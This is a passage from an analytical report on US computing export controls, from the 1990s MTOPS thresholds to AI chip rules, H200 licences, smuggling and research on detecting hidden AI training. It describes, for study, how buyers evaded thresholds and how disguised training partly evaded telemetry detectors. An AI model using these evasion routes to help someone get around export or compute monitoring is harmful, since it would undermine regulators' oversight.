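The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Ratings are in weighted teraflops (WT), each equal to a trillion weighted operations per second. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit floating-point numbers counts as zero, so instructions that process short numbers for sound and video no longer inflate a rating. The new threshold was 0.75 WT. A computer with ordinary processors could therefore reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a licence on this ground, while a vector machine could reach only about 0.83 trillion.

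Games estimated that 16 vector processors, each with a peak of 10 billion operations per second, would do as much useful work as 800 ordinary processors with a peak of one billion each. By peak speed alone, the ordinary machine looks five times as powerful. The weights in the APP formula remove most of this distortion but not all of it, giving the vector machine 0.144 WT and the ordinary machine 0.24 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the weight of 0.3 was a rough approximation based on a range of applications.

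Officials had considered the simpler measure of counting processors, but manufacturers were putting more and more into each chip, and experts had told GAO that there was no agreed definition of a processor. They had also considered a stricter measure, how quickly data moved from memory or between processors, which would have identified the valuable machines more directly. The bureau said that all the alternatives either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers than the MTOPS formula had. The two weights were a crude substitute for measuring memory speed, but exporters could apply them using published specifications.

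The bureau set the threshold partly in response to the Chinese clusters on the Top 500 list. It expected licence applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90 percent over the next six months, a drop of only six applications.

The new formula, like the old one, did not add up the performance of processors joined by an ordinary network, so home-made clusters remained outside the controls. The reform also raised the threshold for the factory-built machines that competed with them.

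### The total a buyer could assemble

Export thresholds applied to each computer, but a weapons designer cares about the total computing power available for a problem. A buyer who could use several computers at once therefore had no fixed limit, and raising the threshold to catch up with clusters also made the next clusters faster. Three computers at the 28,000 MTOPS threshold would have a combined rating of 84,000. After the threshold rose to 85,000 in 2001, partly because of clusters, three could reach 255,000. A year later the threshold was 190,000, and three could reach 570,000.

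Buyers could also build up a single machine in stages. Congress had required advance notices in 1997, but the Cox Committee cited a Defense Department warning that a buyer could declare a computer below 7,000 MTOPS, let the agencies review it, and later add processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS each, which required no notice.

The 664 computers that companies exported to China in the first two years after the 1997 law had a combined rating of at least 1.3 million MTOPS. GAO gives a higher figure of 1,924 computers approved for China between November 1997 and August 1999, perhaps because many approvals did not lead to a shipment. According to the Cox Committee, full three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear explosion required a computer of at least one million MTOPS. China could not have run such a simulation simply by combining these machines, because they were in hundreds of different places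 and had no fast connections between them. But the total was relevant to how much computing a determined government could bring together, and no licensing officer was responsible for it.

A limit on each buyer's total computing power would have required a record of every computer the buyer owned, including those bought locally or from other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security later tried something similar by judging licence applications on the final size of the system, but a buyer whose purchases all stayed below the threshold never needed to apply. In 1999 Congress asked the Defense Department to assess the cumulative effect of licensed exports of sensitive technology, but most computers suitable for a cluster did not need a licence. American records could not have supplied the rest of the total. The Cox Committee estimated that Chinese companies made about 60 percent of the roughly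 4.5 million ordinary personal computers, servers and workstations that China acquired in 1998.

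## AI chip controls since 2022: thresholds and conditions on use

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security brought back strict performance thresholds, this time for chips used to train and run AI models. The 1990s rules rated whole computers, so a buyer could stay below the threshold by buying several small ones and linking them. The new rules rate each chip, and a server that contains a controlled chip is controlled too.

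### From MTOPS to total processing performance

Adjusted Peak Performance, the measure that replaced MTOPS in 2006, was a poor guide to AI chips. It counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, whereas AI models run mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The bureau therefore chose a rating that counts numbers of any length, which it later named total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

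If a chip can handle several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest result. Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. Like MTOPS, TPP describes a theoretical peak that real programs rarely reach.

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it rated at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials included the second condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions, with a rating of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes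 per second. It later sold them the H800, a version of its faster H100 with slower links. Both chips were legal to export and gave Chinese developers nearly all the calculating speed that the rule was meant to deny them.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials dropped the condition on links, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. They also added a second measure:

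Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it rated 4,800 or more, or if it rated at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. If a designer divided the H200 into six smaller chips, each with a sixth of its area and speed, each chip would rate only about 2,600 but would still have a density of about 19, so it would need a licence. The density threshold stopped buyers from replacing one controlled chip with several uncontrolled ones, the way they had once replaced supercomputers with clusters. A chip rated below 1,600 still falls outside these thresholds, but a buyer would need about ten of them to match one H200 and would lose some of their speed in linking them.

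Nvidia also designed its next chip for China, the H20, to stay within the new limits. The rule's lower band, in which exporters had to at least notify the bureau, started at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Neither rule limited how quickly memory could supply a chip with data, which MTOPS did not measure either. The H20's memory was nearly as fast as the H200's.

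### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three groups, similar to the four tiers of 1996. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, and buyers in China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. The remaining countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would each have had a quota of about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H200s.

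Approved data-centre operators could exceed these quotas. A company headquartered in the United States or a close ally could apply for a single authorisation covering most of the world. In return, it had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. Companies from the middle group needed a separate authorisation for each country, each with its own ceiling. Both kinds of operator had to meet security standards and report to the bureau. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains a copy of them can run the model.

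The quotas would have limited the total computing power in each country, which no 1990s threshold did, but they never took effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

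During those 18 months, companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the bureau's guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences wherever they operated.

### Conditions on selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes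 per second.

These limits fit particular products. The MI325X is rated at about 20,900 and has a bandwidth of 6,000, so it falls just below both. Officials probably also set the 190,000 MTOPS threshold in 2002 to fit a popular server. But they justified that increase on the grounds that such computers were widely available, and nobody claimed that China could easily get chips like the H200 elsewhere. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

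Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any order in the United States or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. For each product, the total TPP it ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers.

Other conditions concern the buyer. Military and intelligence users may not receive the chips or have remote access to them, and neither may anyone working on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its customers and physically protects the chips. It must also list any cloud customers in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or owned by companies there. A buyer that rents out computing power needs the bureau's agreement to pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone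 not named in the application.

An independent American laboratory must test each shipment in the United States before export, though it may test a sample instead of every chip. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee.

| Subject | Strictest 1996 safeguard plan | H200 licence under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promises | Buyer, with its government's certification | Exporter, partly on information from the buyer |
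| Permitted uses | Only those on the licence | Any except military, intelligence and weapons work |
| Remote users | Guard checks each session | Buyer screens customers; exporter lists those from named countries |
| Usage logs | Guards read them daily | Not required |
| Checks on site | Maker's staff, quarterly audits and yearly inspections | Not required |
| Results of the work | Guards may examine output | Limits on who receives trained models |
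| Hardware rating | Exporter calculates it | American laboratory confirms it |
| Quantity | Monthly limit on processor time | Half of the product's American sales |

The 2026 conditions cover the chip and its sale in much more detail than its later use. In 1996, an inspector could at least compare a program with a list of approved uses. For an H200, an inspector would have to show that apparently civilian work was military, and the rule does not require the buyer to keep logs that might help. The bureau promised to "routinely confirm" relevant certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but it did not set a number of visits, whereas Congress had required officials to visit every high-performance computer in Tier 3.

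The restriction on model weights has no equivalent in the 1990s safeguard plans. It makes sense because a trained model may be more useful to a military than access to the chips. But a buyer can copy the weights onto ordinary storage devices, and the rule includes no procedure for anyone outside the company to detect the copying.

Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, write that the conditions are difficult to audit once the chips are in China. Owners can move them after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and the Chinese government's policy of combining military and civilian industry makes the two hard to tell apart. They also point out that sending the chips through an American laboratory to confirm their performance lets Washington collect its 25 percent as a tariff.

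### Few shipments, then a halt

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. But on 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

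In August the first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company was understood to have a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That condition is surprising because the January rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers abroad.

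Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). By 17 November the company had stopped shipping them and had left further sales out of its forecast.

The Chinese government had also limited imports. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved only some purchases of foreign chips, sometimes on condition that the buyer also bought Chinese ones, and warned companies not to buy abroad unless they had to. Sales volume is therefore a poor measure of how strict the American conditions were.

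### Computing power that companies rent

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in Malaysia or Singapore, and until November 2026 American export rules generally allowed this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces the policy to a 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed in 2014. This was looser than the old safeguard plans, which required buyers to get permission for remote users.

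The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrowed this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (roughly 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies to a later transfer or change of use, even if the chips originally went to a permitted customer.

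Unlike the MTOPS formula, the new rule counts data centres together if their operator links them to share work, as Morrison Foerster explains. A customer might still divide its work among unlinked providers. Members of Tang and Tran's working group, discussing earlier proposals, thought a threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch a sensitive job that a company could split among about ten clusters. A lower threshold would bring many more harmless users under scrutiny.

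The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a website shows its users. Officials considered these systems much less of a security threat, just as they had eased the conditions for shops, banks and airlines in 1996. But the same chips can train a general AI model when the website is less busy. The exemption therefore depends on the company being honest about how it uses a general-purpose machine, or on someone being able to check, as it did with the weather centres of the 1980s.

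The rule also adds licence requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. Qualifying American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the bureau's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal.

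The controls depend heavily on what exporters and data centres know about their customers. The bureau expects them to investigate ownership and screen users carefully, but they lose business when they find a problem. Milhollin made the same complaint about the 1996 rules.

### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He and the company had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had not knowingly diverted chips. His admission is strong evidence that smuggling took place because it was against his own interest, but it does not show how many chips went to China.

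Much of the questioning at the Senate hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out computing power. According to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, and the equipment often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed it. Huang testified that Megaspeed eventually seemed unwilling to have every box inspected, and Nvidia put it on a no-sale list in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating.

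This inspection was harder than most in the 1990s. An official visiting a Russian university had to find one large computer and read its serial number, whereas an inspector in a warehouse has to account for every chip in a large shipment. A few missing boxes could hold as much computing power as a small company needs. Huang blamed "our customers' customers' customer", which may be self-serving, but chips can now pass through several buyers, while Cray sold directly to its customers.

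H200 sales to China alone were estimated at close to a million chips, far more than makers of high-performance computers in 1995 had thought they could track. Tang and Tran's working group therefore considered the market too large for regulators to monitor fully.

Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that one Republican senator also demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department had told Nvidia about Megaspeed. The letters could help establish whether Nvidia was never warned or failed to act on a warning.

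### Bills to track chips

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers or buyers to provide a way to verify that an exported chip has not gone to a forbidden country. The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including inspections, written assurances from companies and signals from the chip that give its approximate location. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

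The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. However, according to Tang and Tran, Nvidia has developed software that can report which country some of its newest chips are in. They say early location systems are precise to a few hundred miles, which could show that a chip had left Malaysia for Beijing but not that it had moved across a city.

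*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random or short-notice ones, so a buyer could prepare for them. China's six-month limit on inspections had a similar weakness in 1998.

On the day Huang testified, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But even a perfect location signal would mainly prevent smuggling and would not show what a chip was computing.

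### Whether the 1990s predict the outcome

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks the United States is repeating an old mistake. He argues in a CEPA article that buyers got around the MTOPS thresholds by combining slower chips, and that progress in computing forced officials to keep raising them. He also argues that those controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry, and expects the present ones to strengthen it further. He cites satellites and drones as other examples. After Washington refused to sell drones to Turkey, for instance, Turkish companies developed their own and became competitors.

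The growth of clusters and the repeated increases in the threshold bear out his first two points. His third point is harder to establish. India built the Param while it waited for a Cray, but American companies were selling China hundreds of computers in the late 1990s, mostly without individual licences. Such loose controls seem unlikely to have been the main reason China invested in chips. The Chinese government also had its own reasons to want a domestic industry.

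Defenders of the current controls can reply that AI chips are much harder to replace than the processors of the 1990s. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, so a buyer there who cannot get an H200 will struggle to build an equivalent. The November rule also narrows the ways chip factories can show that a customer's advanced design does not need a licence.

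Concentrated manufacture is a strong argument, but it is only part of the difference between today's AI chips and the fast processors of the 1990s. A few American companies dominated that earlier market too, but officials gave up on controls largely because the same processors went into ordinary computers that sold by the million. Restricting them would have meant restricting a large part of the American computer industry.

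Today's leading AI chips are specialised, expensive and sold mainly to data centres, which makes them easier to separate from ordinary goods, but the separation is not complete. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, had a performance rating above 4,800 when it went on sale in 2022, and the company later made a slower version for China. If ordinary graphics cards keep improving, officials will have to either restrict them or raise the threshold, the same choice their predecessors faced with the Pentium III.

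It is well established that advanced chip manufacture is concentrated, that chipmaking equipment is controlled, and that the rules now treat linked machines differently. Limits on performance density make it harder to substitute several small chips for a large one, and the November rule adds up computing power across linked data centres. Lewis's objection about combining chips therefore applies less directly to the present rules. Customers can still divide work among separate providers, however, and smugglers ignore thresholds.

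How long China will remain behind is much less certain. Tang and Tran report that the H200 generally keeps an advantage over Huawei's chips in software, networking and energy efficiency, but that the gap narrows when engineers closely tailor a system to Chinese hardware. They also say that permission to buy H200s did not appear to change the Chinese government's push for self-sufficiency. This makes it less likely that looser controls would now keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Lewis could still be right, since the earlier restrictions may have persuaded Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers.

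## Whether permitted uses of AI computing can be checked

The strictest safeguard plans of 1996 let users run a certified program at full power but not change it. A comparable rule for AI would let a buyer run finished models on its chips but not train new ones. The American conditions on H200 sales contain no such rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one as part of a treaty led by the United States and China. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, but it would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

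Exporters might benefit from such checks too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if governments could verify how foreign buyers used AI chips, they might allow some sales that country-wide bans now block.

### How training differs from inference

To answer a question, a model passes the text through its layers of weights and produces a reply, usually one word or part of a word at a time. This is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Training begins by passing an example through the model in the same way. The computer then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Developers of large models repeat these steps on thousands of chips for weeks or months.

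Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much calculation as processing it. Adjusting the weights also stands out, because the chip spends most of that time moving data to and from memory and its power use briefly drops.

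An observer may therefore be able to tell training from inference without seeing the model or the data. The uses forbidden in the 1990s would have been much harder to detect this way, since power measurements probably would not have shown whether a computer was simulating an explosion or forecasting the weather.

### The conditions of 1996 and their counterparts

Most of the main conditions on the Bureau of Export Administration's list have a counterpart in current research on AI chips.

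| Condition in 1996 | Counterpart for AI chips | State of the research in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and the maker's staff certify each program | The operator declares its approved work, and a monitor looks for anything else | Works in a laboratory test of the current a chip draws |
| The operating system records a statistical profile of each job | Software classifies the work from a chip's readings or power use | Works in tests on up to eight linked chips; some disguises still succeed |
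| Monthly limit on processor time | Limit on the computation that goes into training | Providers already record chip-hours; tamper-resistant meters are a proposal |
| Guards read and keep usage logs | The chip signs its own records, or devices record all of a site's data traffic | Chips can sign a record of how they started up; the site-wide system is a design |
| The maker's staff work on site | Inspectors and cameras watch large facilities | Possible now if the owner allows access |
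| Guards and committees vet users | Cloud companies check who their customers are | Practical for one company; harder across several |

### Classifying work from a chip's readings

In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had yet systematically tested the modern equivalent of the 1996 job profiles against deliberately disguised jobs. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later.

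Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their 1,404 runs covered nine models of chip and included training, inference and work unrelated to AI, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They used the recordings to build a classifier, a program that decides whether a new recording shows training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook about 3 percent of the other work for training.

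Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. Once retrained on a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. A real evader might invent a new one, so they also tested the classifier on types of disguise that they had left out of its training data. Its average accuracy on these was 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent if the average included evaders who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Against those evaders alone, it detected between 43 and 87 percent of the disguised training.

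Training on several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of it. This is encouraging because the training that a treaty would forbid needs many chips. But the largest machines tested had eight chips, so the result may not hold for training on several thousand.

An owner who controls the software around a chip could falsify its readings, so the method also needs hardware that protects the readings and the program that analyses them. The 1996 profiles had a similar weakness because they came from a computer in the buyer's building.

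In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 and recorded the current in five-second stretches, using none of the chip's own readings. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other activity. The detector separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

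Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways. For each disguise, they tested a detector that had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth between 48 and 88 percent of the time. An extra rule raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent, but they had designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how the detector would cope with a new disguise. The four disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent.

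All of this was done on a single chip, with models of at most 21 billion weights. A regulator would also need physical access to fit the probes and a way to know that nobody had tampered with them.

### Looking for anything outside the declared work

A detector that recognises forbidden work has to anticipate how an evader will disguise it. Certification in 1996 instead meant approving programs in advance. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applies much the same idea to AI. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's supply current and fitted a detector only to the permitted work, inference and idling. The detector flagged anything that looked different.

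The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in any of five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are the best results so far, but they depend on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson found that gaps or corrupted data could undermine the whole check. AI companies often change their models and software, so inspectors would presumably have to make new recordings after each change and be sure that no training was running during the recording.

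Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a suitable system, designed to catch people smuggling out a model's weights. The operator's server logs every input and output, along with the model version. A separate, isolated server then reruns a random selection of the inputs and compares the results with the logged outputs. Under a ban on training, the same procedure could show whether the logged inference had taken place.

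Random sampling works well even for enormous logs. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks would detect, with 96 percent confidence, an operator that had falsified 0.1 percent of its records, however many records there were. The 1996 conditions also required random samples of users' data but did not specify how many. A small mismatch would not prove that a record was false, because AI chips do not always give exactly the same answer twice. Sampling can also test only the work that the operator chose to log.

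### Limits on computation

A monthly limit on processor time, like the one in the 1996 list, would not work for a company allowed to run inference day and night, because the company could use some of those hours for training without exceeding the limit.

Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of its chips' work, and inspectors verify the entries. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

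At a site with 100,000 H200 chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the computing to rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations in any given month. If each chip sustains 40 percent of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, such a run would take about 700,000 chip-hours. The site could finish it in seven hours with all its chips, or in a month with only 1 percent of them.

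A meter on each chip would make this easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that would count the operations behind each intermediate result and pass the total on in a verifiable "receipt". Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training starts from and add up the operations that went into the finished model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the hardware enforce a ceiling on operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes chips that would need a licence to operate. A government that controlled the licences could stop a machine from running, which no safeguard plan allowed.

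These are all proposals. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Ansari considers them weak against a hostile owner because Nvidia designed them to find faults. Ansari also cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter.

Engineers could instead restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the constant exchange of results in a large training run. They considered this promising in 2024, but it has become less so because developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, over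 ordinary internet connections. Such models are small by current standards, but clusters undermined the MTOPS thresholds in much the same way.

### Records that the operator cannot rewrite

In 1996 guards on the buyer's side kept the logs, but modern chips can sign some records themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the method, called remote attestation. As a chip starts up, it measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that its hardware protects. Someone far away can then confirm which chip it is and how its owner has configured it, without trusting the rest of the computer.

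Nvidia already builds such keys into the H100. A signed start-up record shows which system software the chip loaded, but a chip running genuine software can still train a model. Ansari judges signed evidence of the work a chip does to need more research, partly because the H100's protected mode did not yet cover jobs that run across many chips.

A more ambitious design, proposed by Cankaya and colleagues, would leave the chips unchanged and put a device on every data cable between a site and the outside world. The device would turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the original data. Inspectors would hold only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could then choose a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Neither side would have to rely on a processor supplied by the other. The operator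 could also monitor the link to the inspectors to confirm that it carried only hashes.

The device is meant to make it infeasible to send the results of secret training out of the building unnoticed, but it would not prevent the training itself. It would also require guards or cameras, since someone could otherwise add another cable or walk out with a disk. It is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

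*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) covers a harder case, in which an inspector can trust neither the computer nor the chip. It found that delays in calculation and memory access can show how heavily someone is using a chip. These delays could reveal activity on a supposedly idle machine, but that falls far short of identifying the work as training.

### Inspectors on site and checks on customers

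Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. The draft treaty would begin with inspectors who have continuing access to the chips, and would rely on them less as hardware checks improved. The inspectors would be there far more often than the officials who were supposed to visit once a year under the strictest safeguard plans, and they would have no commercial interest, unlike the maker's engineers.

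The checks that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends for chips already abroad also include cameras and inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor. One practical problem is finding a suitable camera. The tamper-proof cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not sold commercially. The paper identifies a security camera that seems suitable, but its researchers could not confirm that it stamps recordings with the time and place.

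The operator's employees might notice more than a camera records. Baker and colleagues include confidential interviews and whistleblower protection among six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Governments could introduce both fairly quickly. How well they worked would depend on how many people had to know about a violation and how loyal those people were. A large training run needs skilled engineers, so it would be hard to keep the number of people who knew very low.

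Checks on users once took place in the computer room and now fall to the cloud company. Under "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, a company that rents out chips must find out who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. A 2023 US executive order required identity checks on foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari regards the checks as straightforward for a single company, but a customer can divide its work among several. Ansari also describes a proposal for each company to add up a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set levels, without looking at the customer's data. However, accurate identity details do not show whether a customer is training a model.

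### What an operator will let inspectors see

An inspector in 1996 could ask to read a program's source code, input and output. A weather centre had few secrets to protect, but an AI company's weights may be its most valuable property, and its computers also hold its customers' private questions and documents. Baker and colleagues therefore require any verification system to protect models, data and code from the verifiers.

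Very detailed measurements of power and temperature can give secrets away, even though they contain no text or weights. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered a model's structure and weights from chips' physical signals, and others in which researchers reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. A rival government could therefore use its probe to spy as well as to monitor.

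Checks may work with less detailed recordings. The probe on the H200 took 10 million samples a second, but the detector worked nearly as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second. The classifier that used the chip's own readings needed only one set of them a second. Sampling less often ought to reveal less about the model, though someone should test that before a company agrees to the recordings.

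Repeating the work makes secrets harder to protect, because somebody has to run the real model on the real input. The usual proposal is a small data centre that both sides trust to do the checking without leaking anything. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues still listed it as an unsolved task in 2025.

### When inference prepares the next training run

The safeguard plans of the 2000s named the work they prohibited. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *'Standard' SSP Requirements* barred buyers from designing nuclear explosive devices, their specially designed components or complete rocket systems. An expert who found a program for such work on a civilian computer would have known that it broke the rules, even if an ordinary export official did not recognize it.

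Inference can help with training without looking any different. Suppose a company has a model solve 100,000 programming problems. The solutions may be for customers, or the company may use them as examples to train its next model. The chips do the same work either way, so even a perfect detector would report inference in both cases. Any violation happens later, when someone trains on the results, perhaps at another site.

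Developers already use inference to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take much of the computing. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of another. Ansari lists this among the ways to stay below a limit on training. Some models also give better answers with more computing time per question, so more inference can make them more capable without further training.

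A ban that covered every site would be less vulnerable to this, because the examples are of little use until someone uses them to adjust a model's weights, and a monitor could catch that step. But an export licence covers only particular chips, so a buyer could run inference on licensed American chips and train on Chinese ones. Every report about the American chips would be accurate, but none would reveal the training.

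Scher and colleagues admit that a limit on training would not be enough if a model were already dangerous to run or could do a large part of AI research by itself. Governments would then have to control inference too, with more intrusive checks. They wrote this in late 2025, when some large technology companies were already saying that AI wrote a substantial part of their code.

### A few large sites

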